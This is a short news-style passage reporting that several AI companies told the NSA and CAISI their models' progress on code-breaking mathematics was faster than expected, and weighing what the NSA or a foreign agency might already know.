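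Code-breaking is an exception in the cyber field. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their work on the relevant mathematics was progressing faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. They know far more than the NSA about how to get such results from their models. But they can't know how much of the mathematics the NSA's code-breakers have already worked out in secret, or whether a foreign agency that stole the results would learn anything new from them.
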